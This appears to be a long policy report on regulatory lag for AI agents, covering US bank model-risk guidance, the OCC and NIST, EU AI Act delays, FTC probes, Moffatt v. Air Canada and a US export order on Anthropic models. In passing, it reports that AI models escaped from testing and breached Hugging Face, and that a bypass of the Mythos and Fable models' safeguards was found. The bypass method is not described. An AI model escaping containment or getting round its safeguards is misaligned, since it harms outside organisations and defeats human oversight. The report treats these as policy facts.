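NIST appears level with Singapore in the first table only because the table counts the start of NIST's project. NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and gave the public until 9 March to respond. The request's 24 questions cover threats, defences, testing, limits on what agents can reach, and research priorities. NIST chose the scope well by asking only about agents that cause lasting changes outside themselves and leaving out ordinary chatbots. One question is about multi-agent systems, and another is about how far developers have got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

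None of this requires or recommends any action. NIST published its general framework 18 months after a similar request in July 2021. At the same pace, finished guidance on agents would arrive in July 2027, a lag of 30 months. It could come sooner, because NIST completed the generative AI profile within nine months of a presidential order that set a deadline.

### Fifteen years of model rules for US banks

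US bank regulation is a useful test of what happens when regulators apply an old instrument to a new form of system, because banks took the instrument seriously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing such models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

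All three federal banking agencies replaced their model risk management guidance on 17 April 2026. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the old and new versions.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex methods only, without spreadsheets or fixed rules |
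| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Banks concerned | No size limit, until the FDIC set one of $1 billion for its banks | Mostly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understand the model and monitor its results |
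| A bank that departs from it | Unclear, since the text refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The agencies excluded generative and agentic models from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Suppose a bank runs the instalment agent from the earlier examples. A statistical model estimates whether the customer will repay, and a language model reads the bank statements, consults the estimate and grants the credit. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank should check how well the statistical model's estimates match actual repayments, but the guidance does not cover the language model, which might read the wrong customer's statement.

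The 2011 text would also have served this bank badly. It applied to methods with a quantitative output, and an agent's output is an action, such as opening a credit account. A bank could have filled in the old validation forms for its agent every year without learning much. By excluding agents, the regulators replaced a text that fit them poorly with a gap, which at least nobody could mistake for oversight. This report calls the first problem a lag in fit and the second a lag in time.

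### Whether banks were free to do as they liked

Most lawyers and practitioners answered that tools excluded from the guidance were still subject to supervision. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo explains that the general risk management expectations for banks still apply to these tools. The agencies wrote that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance, and a footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

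American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article, defends the exclusion on practical grounds. It argues that validation before use, which works for a credit model with fixed inputs and a documented method, is close to impossible for a product that its vendor updates continuously and that staff apply to problems its developers never considered. It also warns against excessive caution, because attackers do not wait for validation and a bank whose rules keep it from using AI to find software flaws may be less safe.

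American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the opposing case, accepting that the old framework did not fit but objecting that nothing replaced it. Under the 2011 guidance, every model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in one process, each passing its output to the next, a bank may be unable to name the person accountable for the result. The article suggests checking whether the bank could name the human accountable for the performance of each agent in a critical process.

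Both articles agree that duties remain, but they differ over how much a general duty accomplishes. A general duty requires a bank to be careful but doesn't specify how many test cases are enough. Its effect also depends on examiners who are willing to criticise. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to withdraw recent policies that make such criticism harder, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. General duties are a reasonable stopgap if examiners ask about agents, but much weaker otherwise.

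### The promised questions and the November framework

In April the three agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". It had apparently not appeared by early December. The agencies had made an earlier request about AI, which ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported on 29 March. CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views* lists the five agencies behind that request, which asked about governance, controls and whether banks needed anything clarified.

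Regulators did gather information in other ways. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes examination questions and risk tiers that an umbrella group of state regulators published in September. The same month, Harker argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that federal examiners could make do with their existing tools.

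Then, on 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the term that an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence", so it covers simple systems as well as powerful ones. The April guidance still applies to older kinds of model (OCC, 2026), so the new framework mainly covers generative and agentic ones.

The OCC framework sorts AI uses by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has delegated and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. A refund agent with a $100 limit would rank as riskier if its limit rose to $10,000, even if the model stayed the same. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory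 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible and which permissions the agent has. The framework also mentions outside agents that deal with the bank through the bank's channels, which would include a customer's agent.

The framework is not binding. A bank "may" document what its agent is for and "may" reassess it after a material change. The OCC also supervises only some US banks. Still, an examiner now has questions to ask that suit the instalment agent.

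The timing weakens the reason given in April. In November the OCC again described the technology as novel and quick to change, but concluded that it should publish a "living document" and update it regularly. If a framework was possible despite that novelty in November, novelty alone did not rule one out less than seven months earlier. The regulator may have learned something from examinations in between, or the politics may have changed. The OCC also had help from AI in preparing the document, which a person reviewed, edited and approved.

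### Drafting time and missing standards

The formal route can take years, as it has in the EU. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for high-risk systems such as the instalment agent were due to start in August 2026, 64 months later. The June 2026 amendment delayed them. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the duties will now start in December 2027 for such systems and in August 2028, a year later than planned, for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Those dates are 80 and 88 months after the proposal.

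When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited standards that were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and 18 months later only the quality management standard was available.

Slow procedure explains only part of the delay. The Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, while the amendment that postponed it took seven. An amendment is a smaller job than a new statute, but this suggests that EU lawmakers can move quickly when a deadline approaches and enough of them agree. They could presumably have amended the Act's treatment of agents about as quickly.

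The delay also gives standard setters another year to write tests for agents before any company has to prove under Article 15 that its agent is accurate. They may not use the year that way, since their committees work from a request that predates agents' wide use.

### Staff at the AI Office

The AI Office's unit for evaluating and policing advanced models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, as Stan reported. The Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. It expects so small a staff to respond to complaints instead of covering the market systematically. The Commission pays by fixed grades, while AI companies offer the same specialists far larger salaries.

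National authorities are behind as well. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact for the Act, but only eight had told the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this worse, because it is often unclear whether a national authority or the AI Office should handle an agent's problem.

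Staff shortages delay enforcement more obviously than they delay drafting. The people who test models are the ones who would notice that a rule addresses the wrong problem, but they often don't write the guidance. Singapore has a small government and still published first, so headcount cannot be the main reason others took longer.

### What companies know and regulators do not

In January 2026, NIST asked the public whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet and how anyone could measure their traffic there. Its need to ask suggests that people outside government held this information. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post.

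Academic research could have filled some of the gap, but it was late too. Raji and Bashir began with over 3,000 papers from 2020 to 2025 and were left with 21 after removing duplicates, papers on other kinds of AI or on vehicles and drones, and work without peer review. Sixteen of those date from 2025, when agents came into wide use, and only one is listed as empirical. The number is small partly because the filter was strict, since much AI research never goes through a journal. Even so, a regulator who wanted peer-reviewed evidence about agents in 2025 would have found mostly theory.

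In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for banks, made a related complaint to the White House's science office. It said staff at the agencies that supervise banks needed to know more about AI, and it blamed gaps in their knowledge for "ungrounded concerns" (CBA, 2025). The group has an interest in calling concerns ungrounded, but a regulator who doesn't understand agents can err in either direction, by blocking a harmless drafting tool or by overlooking a tool that can move money.

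This is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it is weaker here because somebody already has the facts. Regulators can demand documents, and examiners can sit in a bank and ask to see its logs.

### What counts as an agent

A rule for agents has to identify them, and experts disagree about how. Raji and Bashir found one group of scholars who define an agent by its ability to pursue goals independently, and another who start from the relationship between an agent and the person it acts for. One of the articles they reviewed argues that the word has lost its usefulness. The disagreement affects which systems a document covers:

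| System | Bank guidance, April 2026 | NIST request, January 2026 | OCC framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model that scores borrowers | Covered | Not covered | Mostly left to the April guidance |
| Script with fixed rules that pays refunds under $50 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Agent with a language model that pays refunds | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

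NIST's request covers only systems with at least one generative model and a scaffold, so it excludes the script in the middle row. The OCC treats a rules-based program that can start payments as an agent. The OCC's approach is more useful to a bank trying to avoid losses, because a script with a faulty rule can keep paying the wrong people overnight. A researcher studying hijacking would find NIST's more useful, because a script with fixed rules cannot mistake a courier's note for an instruction.

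Disagreement over how to define an agent need not delay an update. Singapore's framework says "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and then lists common features, such as planning over several steps and taking action. That is enough for a voluntary document, because nobody faces a fine in a borderline case. Legislators need a firmer definition, though the EU managed to write one broad enough to cover agents before most people had used any.

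### Lobbying and the wish to compete

The bank guidance gives some indirect evidence of industry influence. In an October 2025 letter, CBA asked the agencies for a "risk-based and innovation-centric" approach to models. Less than six months later, the agencies published guidance that was risk-based and far lighter, and they cited industry feedback as one of their reasons. But CBA had also asked them to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI, and they declined to do so for generative and agentic AI, so the lobby probably didn't dictate the text.

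Officials needed little persuading. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top supervisor, favoured a lighter touch for low-risk AI in a July speech and was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking. The OCC's framework describes the benefits of agents before their risks. State attorneys general, by contrast, want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

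In Europe, the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the Act. They got 16 months for one group of systems and 12 for the other. Their influence is hard to separate from the lack of standards, which was also a reason for delay. One clue is that the final law no longer ties the delay to standards. The Commission first proposed that the duties should start once standards were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a backstop. The adopted version fixes those dates, which gives companies certainty but means that early standards would not bring the duties forward.

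### The case for waiting

A shorter lag isn't always better. A regulator who writes rules for a form of AI that is still changing may get them wrong, and companies then pay to comply twice. The EU AI Act is an example, since its drafters began by regulating systems according to their declared purposes and then had to add a chapter for models that have none.

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a rule written today has a probability p of fitting agents, and one written after w months has a higher probability q. A rule that fits stops the harm, which costs H a month. One that does not fit stops nothing during those w months, and replacing it costs M. The expected costs are:

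Write now: (1 − p)(M + wH)

Wait: wH + (1 − q)M

Waiting is cheaper when

pwH < (q − p)M

If p is 50%, q is 80%, w is 12 months and M is $100 million, waiting is the better choice as long as the harm is below $5 million a month. At $10 million a month, writing now costs $110 million on average and waiting costs $140 million. This calculation ignores everything after the first year, and nobody knows the real figures, but two of its features would hold with more accurate figures.

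The case for waiting weakens as use grows, because H grows with it. An exclusion that made sense when a few banks were trying out agents makes less sense when most of them run several. Waiting is worthwhile only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. If q equals p, the right-hand side is zero, and any harm at all makes acting now the better choice. A regulator who excludes a form and then asks no questions accepts the harm of waiting without learning anything from it. That is why the missing request for information matters, and why the examiners' questions in June 2026 count in the regulators' favour.

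Regulators also have options between a full rule and silence. They can publish a short, non-binding document and promise to revise it, as Singapore did after 12 months and the OCC after 22. Such a document has a low M because few companies will build expensive systems around it. The argument for waiting applies much better to the EU's high-risk duties, where a mistake would be costly for thousands of companies, than to such guidance.

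### Whether law follows technology at all

Some scholars deny that there is a lag to explain. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, argues that technologies and legal orders shape each other as they develop. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has criticised the "law lag" story using the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. People often remember it as scientists seeing the danger first and the law catching up. Hurlbut objects that this version lets scientists decide what counts as a risk and leaves the public and its lawmakers to react. Meg Leta Jones, discussed earlier, similarly wants to examine how lawyers and judges come to define a technology as new.

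Agents provide considerable evidence for this view. The outcome of Amazon's case against Perplexity depended on whether a customer's computer or the company's server contacted the store, so developers now have a legal reason to build shopping agents that run on the customer's machine. If they do, a statute from the 1980s will have influenced how agents are designed in the 2020s. Vendors who limit an agent's manual to returns so that it stays outside Annex III are also shaping the agent to fit the law.

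The bank guidance supports Jones's point in particular. Banks had used AI for decades, so regulators had to choose which AI to call "novel and rapidly evolving," even though the phrase reads like a description of the technology. They included agents in that category in April, and the OCC brought them back under supervision in November using the same description.

The critique doesn't change the months of delay shown in the first table. A bank that started using the instalment agent in May 2026 had no federal guidance written for it until November, and its customers bore the risk in the meantime. The critics would add, correctly, that officials chose this delay, which makes it easier to shorten than if technology alone had caused it.

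## General laws applied without being rewritten

Many older laws mention no technology, so courts and agencies can apply them to a new form of AI as soon as it appears. Customers therefore do not always have to wait for officials to write a rule about agents.

### Rules, standards and named technologies

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what people must do, such as drive no faster than 50 km/h. A standard sets out a harm to avoid or a duty to meet, such as driving with reasonable care, and someone decides afterwards what it required. Either can mention a particular technology or leave it out.

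| | Names a technology | Names no technology |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A chatbot must tell customers that it is not a person | A shop must pay an accepted refund within 14 days |
| Standard | A face recognition system must be reasonably accurate | A shop must not treat customers unfairly |

A change of form mainly threatens the laws in the middle column. If the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that pays refunds without any conversation, the chatbot rule no longer has any effect, but the 14-day deadline still applies. So does the ban on unfairness, although it gives the shop little guidance.

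*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the answer beforehand, while a standard costs more each time someone applies it. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 per case to apply, and a standard costs $1 million and $10,000. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 1,000 cases. If the regulated system changes form twice, and lawmakers have to rewrite the rule at full cost each time, that threshold rises to about 3,200 cases. Frequent changes of form therefore favour standards, except for very common disputes.

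A general law passes the earlier test for robustness only if it predates the new form of AI system and, without being amended, leads to a decision or a change in conduct.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1938 US ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

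From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees who relied on them followed customers, searched them or called the police. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

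According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not considered the risk of misidentifying people, tested the system's accuracy or asked its vendors whether they had. It also used poor photographs, did not track false matches after launch and trained its staff badly. Nobody had written rules for face recognition that listed these failures, but a shop could now check its AI refund agent against most of them by replacing "false match" with "wrong payment". The list has limited authority, though, because Rite Aid settled and no judge ruled on whether each failure was unlawful.

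The FTC has since turned to chatbots and advanced models, but has only gathered information about them.

| Date | Systems | What the FTC did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Rite Aid's face recognition | Filed a complaint and a settlement | A five-year ban and required safeguards |
| September 2025 | Companion chatbots | Ordered seven companies to answer questions | A study |
| October 2026 | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Demanded documents, then testimony | No decision yet |

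The FTC (2025) examined the chatbots under a power to conduct studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". It asked companies how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. These are sensible questions about a product that users may treat as a friend, but the FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's 2026 investigation could lead to a lawsuit. It began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) and is industry-wide, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Each company received more than 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic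 executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Such changes would meet the test for robustness even without a ruling, but they have not happened yet.

The ban may also fit the incidents badly, because it protects consumers, while the models that escaped from testing harmed organisations such as Hugging Face. The demand for marketing materials suggests a way around this, since a company that advertised its models as safe may have deceived its customers even if the models harmed someone else. A company that made no such claim would be harder to pursue on that basis. State attorneys general made a similar argument in October, when they sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about a chatbot's safety, and that case is also undecided.

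### A chatbot's false statement and an agent's act

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the claim.

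In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia, the tribunal applied the law on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show five things:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It was negligent in making the statement.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

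Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

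The decision passes the test for robustness because the tribunal needed no law about chatbots. It also did not need to know how this one worked, which Air Canada never explained. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also presented a weak defence, relying on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

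The same reasoning would cover a refund agent that wrongly promises to accept late returns. If the agent instead cancels a customer's order without telling her, she has not relied on any statement and would need another claim, probably for breach of contract. Negligence is also harder to establish. Reed and colleagues distinguish the user's choice of a goal from the agent's own choice of means. A shop might take reasonable care by testing its agent thoroughly and still face an error that nobody expected.

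The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision on Perplexity's shopping assistant, which applied an anti-hacking law from 1986, did concern an agent's action. Neither those judges nor the Canadian tribunal accepted that software could be responsible for itself. Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot, while Perplexity benefited because the judges treated its assistant as the customer's tool. The Ninth Circuit's decision did not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong item.

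### Product liability and the moment a product leaves its maker

Unlike negligence law, the EU's 1985 product liability directive makes a producer pay for certain harm caused by a defective product even if the producer took all reasonable care. The directive defines a product as any movable item, plus electricity, so for decades lawyers could dispute whether software counted, particularly if a customer downloaded it. The directive does not mention AI systems, but it was written with physical goods in mind.

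The EU adopted Directive 2024/2853 to replace the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly lists software as a product, but it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive therefore fails the robustness test for software, because lawmakers had to rewrite it before its coverage was clear.

Under the old directive, a producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. A kettle manufacturer, for example, should not have to pay because a customer later rewired the kettle. But software developers often keep changing a product after they sell it. The new directive keeps the defence but withdraws it for several kinds of defect within the manufacturer's control.

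| What causes the defect after sale | 1985 directive | New directive |
|---|---|---|
| A customer rewires a kettle | Defence available | Defence available |
| The vendor's update disables an agent's safety limits | Arguably available, if software counts at all | Not available |
| The vendor fails to supply a necessary safety update | Arguably available | Not available |
| A customer connects a tool without the vendor's involvement | Arguably available | Probably available |

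This suits agents much better than a single date of sale. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. A vendor that can still update its agent cannot rely solely on the agent's condition when it was sold.

The directive still would not cover the $240 that a thief took from the shop, because it compensates for death, injury, and damage to some property and data, but not for purely financial loss. The shop would have to rely on its contracts or on negligence law. A person whose home agent deleted all the family photographs might have a claim under the directive.

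### Data protection and discrimination

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers the processing of personal data by almost any automated means. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used it to fine the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) puts the fine at €5 million and links it to problems with age verification. The authority reached its decision without needing a chatbot law, so the GDPR passes the test for companion chatbots.

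The GDPR may also apply directly to the instalment agent. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The shop could not avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommended. But the GDPR addresses only harm that arises from the use of personal data, so an agent that recommended badly made shoes to every customer could still comply with it.

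Anti-discrimination law applies more directly to results. EU equality law prohibits some practices that formally treat everyone alike but put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are adequately justified. Suppose the instalment agent rejects 30% of women and 15% of men with similar finances. A court could ask the shop to justify the difference whether a clerk, a scoring model or five agents made the decisions. But someone has to notice the difference first, and a rejected customer sees only her own result.

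### An export order that removed two models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another US company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

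Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. It disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Two weeks later, Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations, but only for Mythos 5 (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said access would start to return the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A shop whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for more than two weeks despite having done nothing wrong.

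Commerce relied on two existing rules, a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Its order changed Anthropic's conduct within hours. This looks like a clear success only if those rules covered what Commerce did.

Mayer Brown identifies two new steps. Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code. It also treated remote access as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubt Commerce already has that power. If Commerce does not have it, the department extended the law by letter and the order fails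 the test.

*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a customer with developers in Canada. The customer argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce has withdrawn the controls, so a court may have little left to decide.

Export controls also fit the danger poorly. The letter's restrictions were based on nationality, but an American criminal can misuse a tool for breaking into computers as easily as a foreign criminal can. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users in time.

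### Licensing without a licensing law

An executive order from earlier that June had set up voluntary cooperation on new models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. Yet by the end of the month the Commerce Department had decided who could use Mythos 5, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

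Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) considers it voluntary in name only. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

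A licensing statute would normally specify what companies must submit, set criteria and allow appeals. Anthropic instead received a letter that the government did not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that this secrecy and the choice of a single company led some to speculate that the government was targeting Anthropic. It warns that one-off private directives leave industry and the public unaware of the actual threat.

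The government's best defence is urgency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern, and Congress could not have passed a licensing law in a weekend. Urgency justifies a short emergency order better than it justifies secrecy after the models are offline. Commerce could have published its reasons within days, with the technical details of the bypass removed.

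### What companies and customers pay for generality

Vague laws cost companies money before anything goes wrong. A shop told to avoid unfair practices must guess how much testing an agent needs, as banks did when they had only general duties to guide them. A cautious shop may keep a useful agent switched off, while a reckless one can convince itself that a brief trial was reasonable.

Customers can wait years for a general law to be enforced. Rite Aid reached its settlement 11 years after it began using face recognition, and three years after it stopped. Moffatt waited 460 days from the chatbot's answer to the decision. If the shop's agent handles 100 refunds a day and gets one in 100 wrong, it will make about 460 mistakes in that time. Most of those customers will not sue over a pair of shoes. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the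 risks of autonomous AI. Their argument is persuasive for deleted records or money that has reached a thief, but it is too strong for errors that a shop can reverse, since one ruling can persuade the shop to correct hundreds of payments.

The export order shows that an agency can use general powers quickly. But the agency was fast because it skipped the steps that slowed the Canadian tribunal, which heard both sides and published its reasons. A deadline for publishing reasons and a right to a prompt appeal would preserve most of the speed.

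General wording can also hide an assumption about form. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, by law professor Christoph Busch, argues that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. Traders must disclose information in ways that suit people's limited attention, and consumers must explicitly acknowledge that they will have to pay. If a customer's agent orders boots directly from the shop's software, there may be no screen on which to show her the disclosures. It is also unresolved whether the agent can give the acknowledgment on her behalf. The law protects people from manipulative web design but gives no equivalent protection to their agents. Busch proposes building consent, information and redress into the technical protocols that agents use to trade, which would help only if shops and agent developers adopted compatible protocols.

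### The argument against technology neutrality

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the legal scholar Paul Ohm challenged the common view that laws should avoid naming technologies. If a surveillance law covers whatever technology comes next, the police can gain new powers without a new vote by lawmakers. A law that names a technology eventually goes out of date, and lawmakers then have to reconsider its balance between security and privacy.

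Suppose a statute lets the police obtain "any business record". When lawmakers passed it, a shop's records were receipts. Now they include everything customers have told its AI refund agent, perhaps about an illness or a divorce. The police can therefore learn far more about customers under the same wording.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr has defended neutrality in US surveillance law. He supports the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to others. In a commentary that disagrees with him, the Cato Institute summarises two of his reasons: neutrality stops criminals from using new technology to upset the existing balance, and the doctrine is easier to administer than its alternatives. The first reason applies well to the shop, which should not escape its duty to treat customers fairly by replacing a clerk with an agent.

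The third-party doctrine also shows the limits of technological neutrality. It came from cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, which reveal much less than detailed records of a mobile phone's location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine to those location records and held that the police generally need a warrant to get them. Judges had to do the reconsidering that Ohm wanted from legislators.

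Ohm's argument is strongest for laws that give power to the state. If such a power lapses when technology changes, the police have the motive and the influence to ask for a new one, and lawmakers can attach conditions. But when a protection lapses, the people it covered are often scattered and may not know they have lost it. If a consumer law covered only chatbots, customers overcharged by an agent would lose their claim, and the shop would have no reason to ask for a new law.

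## Rules attached to developers, incidents and permissions

A consumer law that names chatbots no longer applies when a shop switches to an agent, while a law that names no technology leaves the shop to guess how much testing is enough. Some instruments set specific duties without describing the system's form, by attaching them to the company that develops a model, a harmful incident, a written argument that a system is safe, or the permissions the system holds.

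### Regulating the developer

US law mostly regulates medicines one product at a time and banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say this is because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill already sold does not become more dangerous if its manufacturer is careless a year later. They think AI developers are more like banks, so they favour entity-based rules, which impose duties on a developer based on the developer's own characteristics.

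A sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but bank regulators already have tests for common control, and so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

Suppose a developer lets the model behind a refund agent reason for longer and connects it to a new payment tool. Under a rule about models, someone has to decide whether the result is a new model. An entity-based rule avoids this question because the developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability, however it came about. Such a rule can also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that hundreds of small models working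 together may be as dangerous as one large model, although each took far less computation to train.

Part of the EU's Code of Practice already works this way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider can keep the same arrangement when its chatbot becomes an agent. But only providers of models with systemic risk need to make the commitment, so it still depends on the 10^25 threshold.

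Officials in the US executive branch are considering a stronger version, according to Lawfare. It would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling.

### SB 53 and RAISE still count computation

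California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, less than three months after Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act that December and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Compute test | Money test |
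|---|---|---|
| Sample entity-based trigger | None | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
| RAISE, December 2025 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Over $100 million in total on training compute |
| RAISE, final version | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |

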